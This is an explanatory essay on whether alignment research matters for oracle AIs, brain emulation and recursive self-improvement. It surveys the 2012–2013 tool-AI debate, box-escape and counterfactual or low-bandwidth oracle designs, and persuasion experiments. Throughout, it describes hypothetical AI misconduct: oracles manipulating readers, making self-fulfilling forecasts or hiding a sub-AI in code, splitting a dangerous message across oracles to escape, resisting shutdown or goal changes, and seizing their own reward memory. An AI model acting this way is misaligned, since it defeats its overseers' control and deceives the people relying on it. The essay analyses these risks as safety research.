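# Which Paths to AGI Make Alignment Research Relevant: Oracles, Brain Emulation and Self-Improvement

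## What are the three paths, and what would make alignment research relevant to one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work a capable human can do. Researchers differ on how capable an AI must be to qualify. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, uses a demanding definition, under which an AGI matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Alignment research is technical work on making an AI pursue the aims its designers intend. An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims they did not intend.

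An AI system can do what its reward or instructions specify without doing quite what people meant. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) retells two examples. In the first, researchers rewarded a software agent for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes in a garden, and the agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. The second is a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives tumours to every living person because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

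Eth (2017) observed in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that most alignment research has focused on AGI that programmers build from the ground up. AGI could also take the form of an AI that only answers questions, or a computer copy of somebody's brain, and it is much less obvious that the same research would change anything in those cases.

### Oracles, and Bostrom's other classes

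An oracle is an AI whose only output is answers to questions. A pocket calculator is already a superhuman oracle for arithmetic, and the proposal is to build one that can answer questions on any subject. Most of the appeal is that a person decides whether and how to act on its answers. *Thinking inside the box*, an early paper on controlling such systems, presents this restriction as a narrower alternative to solving the general problem of superintelligent systems with flawed goals, but still finds considerable difficulties with it.

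The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes oracles from three other classes of advanced AI. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. A tool is a system not designed to behave in a goal-directed way. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of part of his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks each class could more or less emulate the others, and that their order of safety is less obvious than it looks. For example, a genie that receives only questions works as an oracle, while an oracle works much like a genie if obedient staff carry out the plans it writes.

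The standard example of a tool is Google Maps, which Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave in 2012. *Superintelligence 16*, from the same reading group, reprints the passage. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky contrasted this with an agent, an AI that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, but the tool displays the result while the agent carries out the action. Designers could build an oracle as a tool or as an agent that can act only through its answers. In a 2013 conversation, researchers were still arguing over whether an AI that only answers questions needs alignment at all.

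### Whole brain emulation

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular scanned brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, divide the work of building one into three parts. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in the living animal. After the animal dies, they preserve its brain, slice it and image the slices to map which neurons connect to which. Then they fit a model to both sets of data and run it, preferably inside a simulated body, to compare its behaviour with the animal's.

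Here, an "emulation" matches a brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes, at some chosen level of detail, while a simulation only has to match the outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. If someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably make one up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. This matters for alignment because the hope that an emulation will share a person's values depends on its sharing the causes of that person's conduct, not just imitating their manner.

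Nobody has emulated a human brain, and no method yet records more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with every spike resolved. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that a company, Eon Systems, says it has connected a fly-brain model of over 125,000 neurons to a virtual body and plans a mouse version, with 70 million neurons, within two years. When The Decoder wrote, the company had not released the link to the body, which is the new part. Other fly-brain demonstrations spread online in September 2026. Mineault (2026) reviewed them in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by someone who spent a year researching the field, puts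 the first human brain emulation plausibly within a few decades but not within a few years.

### Recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which is then better at that research. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". In the version that Shah and colleagues find plausible, automated research produces more AI systems and more efficient ones, which do still more research, creating a runaway feedback loop. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) distinguishes several mechanisms, including AI that invents better model architectures and AI that produces better training data for its successors, and describes the whole subject as poorly understood.

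Recursive self-improvement was only theoretical for half a century, but it no longer is. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes start-ups founded to pursue it and leading AI companies with the same aim. People still disagree about what counts. At a workshop in October 2026, Conitzer joined a group asked to list the conditions for going ahead, and its members soon found that they had to define the term. A broad definition includes cases where humans still do some of the steps while AI speeds up the rest, which Conitzer thinks already happens. A stricter one requires the AI to do everything, with humans only supplying hardware and giving approval.

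Conitzer also ran a simple trial as an ordinary user, asking an AI to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The AI did so after a single prompt, and when Conitzer asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several, with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the AI that trained it. The trial is decent evidence that present systems can carry out many of the steps, but almost no evidence that they can come up with the ideas needed to build a successor stronger than themselves.

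### Why the paths can mix

One system could combine all three paths, because an oracle is defined by limits on its output, an emulation by how it is built, and self-improvement by how a system develops. For example, an emulated researcher could communicate only through text and answer questions about how to build a faster emulation.

The paths can also follow one another. Eth distinguishes emulation from de novo AGI, which engineers build from scratch like today's machine-learning systems, and from neuromorphic AGI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying a particular person's. Eth expects that if emulations came first, de novo systems would probably replace them, because the brain's architecture limits how far an emulation can advance. Both emulations and de novo systems could improve their own code, though Eth thinks emulations would do so more slowly because the brain is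 messy.

The step from oracle to agent may be shorter still. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a language model on its own is not much of an agent, but developers can embed it in software that takes an objective from the user, has the model write a plan, carries out the plan automatically and feeds back the results. In Karnofsky's terms, this replaces "display" with "execute". An argument that oracles don't need alignment research therefore applies to a system only until someone turns it into an agent.

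### Instrumental goals

A wrong aim is not dangerous by itself, and the agent with the bucket on its head harmed only tomatoes. The argument that capable agents would do worse rests on instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with many other goals. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* presents this argument as two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so making a system more intelligent does not make it kinder. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with widely different final goals will still pursue similar intermediate ones.

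An agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on. A robot told to fetch coffee, for example, can't do it while it is off. The agent also has a reason to keep its present goals. If somebody rewrites an agent that maximises paperclips so that it minimises them, there will be fewer paperclips, so its current goal gives it a reason to resist the rewrite. Money, information and computing power are also useful for nearly any goal.

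Tarsney makes the idea precise by describing an agent's final goals with a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The function is drawn at random, favouring no outcome in advance and ruling no function out. A goal is convergent, roughly, if an agent that maximises its expected utility will more likely than not pursue it. Tarsney finds that power is convergent in a sense, but that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without already knowing something about its final goals. The thesis is not predictive in those situations. It is more predictive when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from randomly selected desires and finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving one's own desires.

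Thorstad is more sceptical, arguing that even if power would help an agent reach its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone that it will go as far as permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also count. Thorstad also sees no reason to expect catastrophe from a slightly misaligned AI, such as one that slightly overvalues green tea.

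This is a good objection to treating catastrophe as the default, but a weaker one to alignment research. Thorstad's other values keep him out of the bank, and alignment research is supposed to ensure that an AI has such values and holds them firmly enough. Thorstad replies that language models already show a fair grasp of morality. When he put Russell's scheme to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, it refused to infect anyone and gave the right reasons. That is real evidence that such systems will not misread an order as crudely as Russell's machine does. But a sound answer in conversation does not establish how a system will behave when it uses tools over a long task, and Conitzer points to several safety failures in leading models over the past two years that people may not have clearly anticipated.

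### A test of relevance

"Alignment" now covers several technical aims, and Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three in *Position*. In the first sense, an AI is aligned if it reliably does the task its user sets, so a fabricated citation is an alignment failure. In the second, it must not worsen undesirable social trends. In the third and oldest, it must not steer the world towards outcomes that people would reject, and the usual example is an AI takeover. Work on one aim can set back another. Reducing fabricated answers makes an assistant more reliable, but it would also make a system with bad aims more competent. The sense relevant to the three paths is a narrow one, closest to the third, that concerns only what a system aims at, so a chatbot that gets a date wrong out of ignorance is unreliable but not misaligned.

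In that sense, alignment research is relevant to a path if three conditions hold:

1. The system could have aims nobody intended.
2. Those aims could cause a catastrophe before anyone corrects them.
3. Research done beforehand could change that.

The tomato agent had an unintended aim, but its designers had plenty of time to correct it, so it fails the second condition. How often designers of stronger systems will have that much time depends a good deal on how fast AI advances. Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities will not make large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and effort going in, which would let developers test and repair their methods along the way. But they also think that automated research could leave very little calendar time for repairs.

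The third condition, that research today would help, is easy to forget. The best-known argument for catastrophic risk, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is that powerful agents are feasible and hard to align, and that they could therefore seek power and disempower humanity. Somebody could accept all of this and still doubt the third condition, because the eventual system may be too unlike anything now available to study, or because later researchers will be much better placed to do the work. Carlsmith's argument is about how large the danger is, but a large danger justifies funding alignment research for a given path only if that research can reduce it in advance.

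### Whose aims cause the harm

Misalignment is only one way an AI could be involved in a disaster. Shah and colleagues sort the possibilities partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In their example of misalignment, an AI confidently gives answers that it has learned are false but that stand up to human scrutiny. In their example of misuse, an AI follows a hacker's instructions to help attack critical infrastructure, so the bad intent is the hacker's.

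A well-meaning user can do damage too. Suppose a grower asks an oracle for the cheapest mixture that will kill a certain pest, gets a correct answer, sprays it, and poisons the river downstream. The AI had no unintended aim and the grower had no wish to hurt anyone; the grower simply did not know to ask about the river. (The "mistakes" in Shah and colleagues' scheme are a separate matter. Those are the AI's own, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.)

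Misalignment can be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. Russell's cancer researchers meant well and worded their order badly, but the case still counts as misalignment. They plainly intended their patients to survive, and a system that follows the wording at the expense of that intention has an aim nobody gave it on purpose. The grower's case involved no such unintended aim, so the grower's protection has to come from a safeguard, which is any measure, inside the AI or around it, that keeps a user's request from causing serious harm. Stopping the hacker requires yet another approach. Intent alignment, which means that the AI tries to do what its user wants, might save the river if the AI mentions it, but it would also make the AI more useful to the hacker. It conflicts with value alignment, under which the AI acts on good values and may refuse a request.

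## Does an AI that only answers questions need to be aligned?

The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked on "Friendly AI", roughly a powerful AI whose goals are good for humanity. When the charity evaluator GiveWell was assessing the institute, Karnofsky (2012) objected in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that it had neglected the simpler option of building AGI as a tool instead of an agent. If he was right, an AI that only displays answers needs very little of what people now call alignment research.

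### Karnofsky's case for tools

Karnofsky's tool, like Google Maps, displays the best-scoring option and leaves the user to act on it. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reprints this part of the critique, the tool also shows that option's likely results and other high-scoring options. Its instructions don't direct it to maximise anything, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone, though it could still misread a question and rank the wrong option first.

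Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked this design in its discussions of oracles. The discussions he had seen described an agent in a box, which people hoped to control by force. He also considered an agent whose utility function made it want to answer helpfully, but thought it would probably be as hard to build as a Friendly AI. He expected tools to be the default, because nearly all existing software could run as a tool. He added that the routes to AGI that rule out a tool, such as copying a human mind without understanding it, would mostly also rule out hand-designed goals. That leaves few cases where a theory of an AGI's goals would be both necessary and usable.

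Karnofsky had tried the idea a year earlier on Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype. In their published emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), he describes the tool as a short program. It turns the user's request into a scoring function, uses a fixed body of data to predict the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action with the highest score. Tallinn worried that nothing would guarantee the prediction step had no harmful side effects. If somebody asked an extremely hard mathematical question, for example, the computation might take over more and more hardware. He also pointed out that anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried the tool for which data to send over the internet to remove oxygen from the atmosphere, and then sent it.

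Karnofsky agreed that such a conversion would probably be easy, and that a greedy or malicious owner would make the tool very dangerous. But he thought that such an owner wouldn't use Friendliness research even if it existed, and that a well-meaning owner who accepted checks from other people wouldn't need it. He claimed that the danger comes from the tool's user, and that a theory of the machine's goals does nothing about users.

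### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that a planning oracle, his name for Karnofsky's tool, poses most of the same hard problems as an agent. It still has to work out what the user wants, model the world, search for a plan and explain the result. Karnofsky names these steps in his program but doesn't explain how any of them works.

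The search step matters because no program can try every possible action. In Yudkowsky's example, the Rubik's Cube, researchers took 15 years to prove that at least one position needs 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position within 20. They still couldn't compute the shortest solution for every position, even though anyone can check exactly what a sequence of moves does. An AGI that plans in the real world would also return a good plan that its search found, rather than the best one. The details of that plan would depend on the search method as well as the request.

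Explaining a plan isn't simple either. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could recommend a move, but the full reason for it was a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an oracle recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists might be unable to confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. After a dozen such answers, its designers would want it to favour plans that people can understand. The program would then choose explanations partly by their effect on the reader's beliefs, so the step that displays the plan would be maximising something too.

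This is a good answer to the idea that displaying a plan is trivial. It is weaker as evidence that tools will go wrong, because Yudkowsky was criticising a sketch and accepted that no particular failure was certain. He also conceded that an oracle that never rewrites itself would spare its designers the problems of self-modification, but he thought those problems were only one part of the work.

### The conversation of October 2013

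Karnofsky and Yudkowsky discussed the argument in person on 27 October 2013 with Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral biophysicist there who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. According to MIRI's published summary, Steinhardt and Amodei thought a question-answering system was relatively plausible and that people could examine its internal state without too much trouble. Yudkowsky thought it would be really hard to build, and that AI systems tend to start out opaque and become only partly transparent later.

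In MIRI's transcript, Steinhardt described a system that understands English well enough to turn a question into a formal query, consults a large database and reports the answer. He suggested that the others disagreed about what understanding English involves. Amodei thought a machine could understand English and still only answer questions, while Yudkowsky, on Steinhardt's reading, thought that understanding would come with enough other reasoning to make the system goal-directed.

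Yudkowsky replied that a goal-free oracle might be possible, but would take 50 years longer to develop than Friendly AI. He expected humans and AIs to build AGI together, and he didn't see how a system without goals could help to design itself, so he thought its programmers would have to understand all the algorithms and do the work alone. Steinhardt and Amodei objected that programmers already get help from software such as proof assistants and compilers. Amodei raised a middle case, a system that searches and scores options internally but does little more at the top level than print an answer. Yudkowsky said this made no sense to him. He thought the question was whether the system scores options by their consequences.

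Amodei noticed that he and Yudkowsky disagreed less than he had thought. Yudkowsky accepted that a truly goal-free oracle would be safe. He only doubted that anyone would finish one before another kind of AGI arrived. That makes alignment research relevant to oracles mainly because of timing, since the first powerful oracle would probably plan.

One of Amodei's suggestions for making a planning oracle safer was to keep as little memory as possible between questions, to give it less opportunity to manipulate its users over time. Yudkowsky doubted that this would help with large projects. He argued that if a system designs an aircraft wing, loses its memory and then designs the rest of the plane to fit, whatever led it to manipulate people the first time would lead it to do so again.

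Yudkowsky then gave an example in which people ask the oracle for the code to run a protein facility that could cure malaria. The code works, but it also contains the seed of a small AI, under a label like "malaria curing efficiency modulator". The oracle doesn't conceal this part, but its explanation is too hard to follow, and people run the code because they want to cure malaria.

Amodei answered that the oracle could print out its predictions. At some point, a world with the extra AI must start to differ from a world without it, and people should see this in the printout. Yudkowsky said they would miss it if somebody, believing a short horizon was safer, had stopped the oracle from predicting more than a year ahead. Steinhardt found this objection strange, and it is a bit contrived. But Yudkowsky's wider worry was that each fix blocks one instrumental goal, and there may be a hundred such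 goals.

Amodei also said that people can always shut the system off while they are only asking it questions. Yudkowsky imagined them first asking the oracle what would happen if they shut it off, and the oracle answering that nanobots would consume the Earth in 19 years. Amodei said he would still shut it off, because leaving it on would require very high confidence in its concepts, values and honesty. Steinhardt replied that without that confidence, using it as an oracle is already dangerous. This seriously weakens the off switch as a safeguard, because it only protects people from answers that alarm them, and the malaria code wouldn't alarm anyone.

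The two sides did agree that their views depended on how difficult transparency would be. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier, and Amodei called this the "linchpin" of the debate.

### How an oracle could do harm unasked

The examples in these exchanges describe several different dangers. In each of them the user means well and the oracle produces only text.

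An oracle could choose answers for their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Changing what the oracle maximises doesn't obviously help. If it maximises good outcomes rather than the accuracy of the reader's beliefs, it may tell useful lies. If it maximises the reader's happiness, it may talk people into taking drugs.

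An oracle that aims only for accuracy avoids those problems but can have another. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* pointed out that a powerful enough oracle could model the effect of its own predictions, and would then favour predictions that make themselves true. Suppose somebody asks it for the chance that a bank will fail. If it announces 5 percent, depositors stay calm and the chance really is 5 percent. If it announces 99 percent, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 99 percent. The oracle would be honest either way, but its expected error would differ. A common measure of error is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. This averages 0.0475 for the 5 percent forecast and 0.0099 for the 99 percent forecast, so an oracle that minimises it would announce 99 percent, and the bank would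 very probably fail.

The same commenter worried that an oracle might also steer people towards questions that are easier to answer. Another replied that it would have no reason to if its only goal were to answer the current question. That is a fair reply about future questions, but it doesn't resolve the bank example, because the forecast and the failure belong to the same question.

With the malaria code, by contrast, the oracle doesn't need to influence anybody, because the user already wants the plan. The harm comes from a part of the code that nobody understands. Amodei thought bad plans would be much less dangerous if they went wrong gradually, since people would stop following them. A long run of good advice followed by one catastrophic piece is more worrying. Steinhardt imagined a set of plans that happened to draw every guard away from a nuclear stockpile, but Karnofsky thought people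 would easily detect that. A few harmful lines in a very long program would be harder to detect. Following advice without understanding it can hurt people even when the oracle is aligned, as with the grower who poisoned the river, but a hidden AI would also have aims that nobody intended.

In each of these dangers, the oracle's standard for a good answer differs from what people want from it. So it can have an unintended aim in the sense that matters for alignment, even though it never acts on the world directly. Some proposed designs try to stop an oracle's answers from affecting its own score.

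### Can answers alone move people?

An oracle that chooses answers for their effect is only a threat if text can change what people do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), using four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a human or an AI that argued for it. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell people whether they were talking to a human or an AI. They measured persuasion against a control group who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

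The experiment was designed to give the humans a good chance. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. Everyone except the randomly chosen workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
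| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Choice of issues, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, coached | About 8 more hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said | 9.7 |
| AI (several leading models) | Instructions to persuade by providing information | About 13 |

The AI seems to have won by producing more text. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the experimental conditions, persuaders who made more checkable claims shifted opinions more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. When more of their partner's claims were wrong, people were barely more likely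 to feel that it had lied. This weakens the argument that an oracle is safe because a person decides whether to act on its answers.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person over the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity raised them by 6.6 pence. So the AI could change what people did with their money as well as what they said they believed, though the stakes were very small.

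Most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations after about four and a half months. This is only partly reassuring for oracles, because an operator could follow an oracle's recommendation to connect it to the internet before the effect faded.

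This study differs from the case of a dangerous oracle in two bigger ways. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about issues on which they could easily change their minds, and an AGI's operators would presumably be more wary. More importantly, the researchers told the AI to persuade people. The study is strong evidence that text is enough to influence people, but it doesn't show that an AI will try to influence them without being asked.

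### What later systems have settled

Steinhardt and Amodei were right that a question-answerer was plausible. Language models now answer questions in ordinary English on almost any subject. They arrived far sooner than Yudkowsky's timetable for a goal-free oracle would suggest, and before anyone had a working theory of Friendly AI. But they don't quite refute him, because he was describing a system whose programmers understood its algorithms well enough to know that it had no goals. Developers train language models without specifying most of what happens inside them, so a model can answer questions without anyone knowing whether it has goals.

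Karnofsky's expectation that AI would stay in tool form has held up less well. Yudkowsky objected in 2012 that most software acts without first suggesting the action to a person. A computer reallocates its memory without asking, and a trading program places its own orders, because consulting a human usually isn't worth the trouble. A systems administrator who commented on Karnofsky's critique described letting programs at work act on their answers once they had become reliable. The software that Tarsney describes, which has a language model write plans and then carries them out, follows the same pattern. Even the persuasion experiments show how little separates the two roles. ChatGPT-4o was both the neutral partner in the control group and one of the persuaders, and the main difference was its instructions.

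Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, recalls once thinking that experts might have good reasons not to worry about AI risk, and that the difference between tools and agents was a strong candidate for such a reason. He changed his view partly because he got to know AI researchers better, so his change of mind is not much evidence about tools as such. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, singles out the value alignment problem as something he had come to take more seriously. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, still makes the complaint behind Karnofsky's original objection. He criticises the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent, an idea that researchers first developed as an idealised model of human decision-makers.

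Both sides thought the argument depended on transparency, which remains unsettled. Language models can explain their answers fluently, which would have looked like a large part of the solution in 2012, but a fluent explanation needn't be the real reason for an answer. Yudkowsky said in 2013 that AI researchers first find a method that works and only then try to make it understandable. That is a fair description of language models, whose developers can inspect every number inside them and still can't fully explain most answers. Amodei's plan to print out an oracle's predictions depends on being able to explain them, because otherwise people would have to take the printout on trust.

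## Can an oracle be designed without dangerous aims, and would it stay an oracle?

An oracle whose score depends on what happens after people read its answer can raise that score by changing what they do. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two designs to prevent this. They assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, would get the highest possible reward by escaping from its box, and could print at least one answer that would lead people to release it. An ordinary reward-maximising oracle would print such an answer.

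### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

One of the designs is the counterfactual oracle. Most of the time, its operators switch it off with a reward of zero and only then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everybody, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. Once the outcome is known, an automatic scorer compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle can't gain reward by influencing a reader, because its reward is zero whenever anyone reads the answer.

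Suppose somebody asks for next month's copper price. The price will be 100 if nobody reads a forecast. But traders react to forecasts, so if they read a forecast of *a*, the price will be 60 + 0.5*a*.

| Forecast | Price if people read it | Error if people read it | Error if the system erases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 110 | 10 | 0 |
| 120 | 120 | 0 | 20 |

With a squared-error penalty, an oracle scored on forecasts that people read has a penalty of (60 − 0.5*a*)² for forecasting *a*. This is zero when *a* is 120, so the oracle forecasts 120, traders push the price up to 120, and the forecast looks perfect. A counterfactual oracle with a 1 percent chance of erasure has an expected penalty of 0.01 × (100 − *a*)², which is smallest when *a* is 100. The factor of 0.01 shrinks the penalty but doesn't change which forecast is best.

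The result holds for any proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true average of the possible outcomes. Under such a rule, the counterfactual oracle reports the average outcome given an erasure. Its answer can't affect that average, because nobody reads an erased answer.

The drawback is that the forecast is wrong once people read it. In the copper example, they read 100 and the price turns out to be 110. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed the same effect by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read the forecast, a company's profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast, so a company heading for a profit of 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones, where profits were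 still 30 percent higher than forecast.

How much this matters depends on the question. A copper trader, who wants the price that will actually occur, gets a worse forecast, but somebody asking about a danger may get a better one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that predictions of risk ought to be self-negating. If an oracle forecasts that a flood will kill 10,000 people and the town then evacuates, the forecast turns out wrong because the warning worked. An oracle scored on the accuracy of warnings that people read would lose points for this.

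The design also makes training slow and laborious. If the system erases and scores 1 percent of answers, an oracle that needs 1,000 scored answers to learn a task has to answer about 100,000 questions. Erasing half of the answers would speed up the learning but leave half of the questions unanswered. A ten-year forecast yields no reward for ten years, and the scorer has to stay secure all that time. The scorer also has to find out the truth without relying on the oracle's answer. For a question about whether a new medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even when the system has erased the answer.

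People also can't just ask another oracle after an erasure. Suppose they always asked one more, and it forecast 100. They would nearly always read that forecast, and the price would be 110. The first oracle could predict this, so it would forecast about 110 instead of 100. If people kept asking new oracles until they could read an answer, the only stable forecast would be 120 again, and the design would have achieved nothing.

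*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model in which the system works out its answer. Real users can then read every answer, so none is wasted. But the design depends entirely on whether its designers can build the planning world correctly and keep the system working from it.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts what the answers can be. The operators write a list of permitted answers and the oracle picks one. At the extreme, the list contains only "yes" and "no", neither of which is likely to persuade anyone to release the oracle. For a more useful oracle, the operators would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter answers. It is hard to see how they could make that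 estimate with confidence for a system much cleverer than they are.

The list also helps define the question. If it contains company names and the oracle's reward depends on how their shares do over the next week, the question is which company's shares will do best. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward of (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of companies and *r* is the rank of the oracle's choice. With five companies, choosing the best earns 1, the third-best 0.5 and the worst 0.

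Some answers are harder to score. If the oracle picks a research project to fund, its operators won't know how the rejected projects would have done. They could also fund another project drawn at random from the list, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. That judgement could be entirely subjective, so the oracle could help with questions that nobody knows how to specify in advance.

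A short list of permitted answers makes escape much harder, but doesn't stop the oracle from influencing events. If the permitted copper forecasts are 80, 100 and 120, the low-bandwidth oracle still picks 120, because people's reactions to that forecast make it come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where giving the answer doesn't change which answer is best. The copper question fails that test, because the best answer would be 100 if nobody saw the forecast.

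The reward for each answer also has to be final before the next question. Otherwise an oracle could give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. For example, suppose the operators trust messages of up to 5 bits (32 possible answers) but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check the first half before running the second oracle. But if they can only check the two halves together, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would gain from the resulting escape.

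Both designs would have made it harder for the malaria code from the 2013 conversation to get through. The code is far too long for a low-bandwidth oracle's list, and a counterfactual oracle has nothing to gain from a hidden part that only works once people run it. But the low-bandwidth oracle can't deliver the useful part of the code either, and the counterfactual oracle could only learn to write such code if an automatic system tested the erased versions by running them.

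Both designs also specify a reward and assume that the system pursues exactly that reward, one question at a time, but training doesn't guarantee this. A system could come to value something that was merely correlated with the reward during training, such as continuing to operate, and an erasure rule would then do little to restrain it.

### Predictors that imitate whoever they predict

A language model might serve as another kind of oracle. Developers first train these models to predict text, so a sufficiently good one might be a predictor with no aims. Hubinger and colleagues examined this possibility in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They proposed "conditioning" the model on some observation, such as the opening of a web page, and having it predict the rest. To get help with an unsolved problem, a user could supply the title and first lines of a future paper that solves it.

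The model predicts the text most likely to follow, and its user doesn't control who the likely author is. If AI systems probably write most research by the date on the page, the most likely author is an AI. If that AI is misaligned, as some may be, an accurate prediction is the text it would write, perhaps including attempts to manipulate its readers. This can happen even if the predictor has no aims of its own. Asking for more impressive work increases the risk, because the better the paper, the less likely it is that a human wrote it.

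Hubinger and colleagues suggested conditioning the model on circumstances in which human authors are more likely, such as an earlier date or a world where some event has halted AI development. They also recommended asking only for work that capable humans could plausibly have produced. These restrictions leave a fairly narrow range of uses, and the approach depends on the model being a predictor. Developers have since trained most of their models further, rewarding them for good answers and completed tasks, so the 2023 analysis now describes the first stage of training better than it describes the finished products.

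### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to change what the predictor learns to predict. In June 2025 he announced LawZero, a nonprofit to develop what he calls Scientist AI. He and others proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which traces unwanted aims to two features of current training.

One feature is reward. A trainer can teach a bear cub tricks by giving it fish, but a full-grown grizzly can simply take the fish. Similarly, an AI that understands its own training might realise that every past reward was a high number in a particular memory location. If it pursues reward, its best plan is to take control of that location and prevent anyone from interfering. The other feature is imitation. Models learn from text by people, who have goals and sometimes deceive each other, so a prompt can lead a model to imitate someone whose goals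 its developers would never have chosen.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the original proposal as a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both account for uncertainty. The aim was to keep the system's intelligence high while limiting the other things that make an agent, its goals and its means of acting. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact version and a mathematical argument that it would be safe.

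Training starts with a step called contextualisation, which turns a sentence from the internet, such as "Red is the best colour", into a record that a certain person wrote it, with the source and date. Only things like direct measurements, executed computations and proven statements enter the data as facts.

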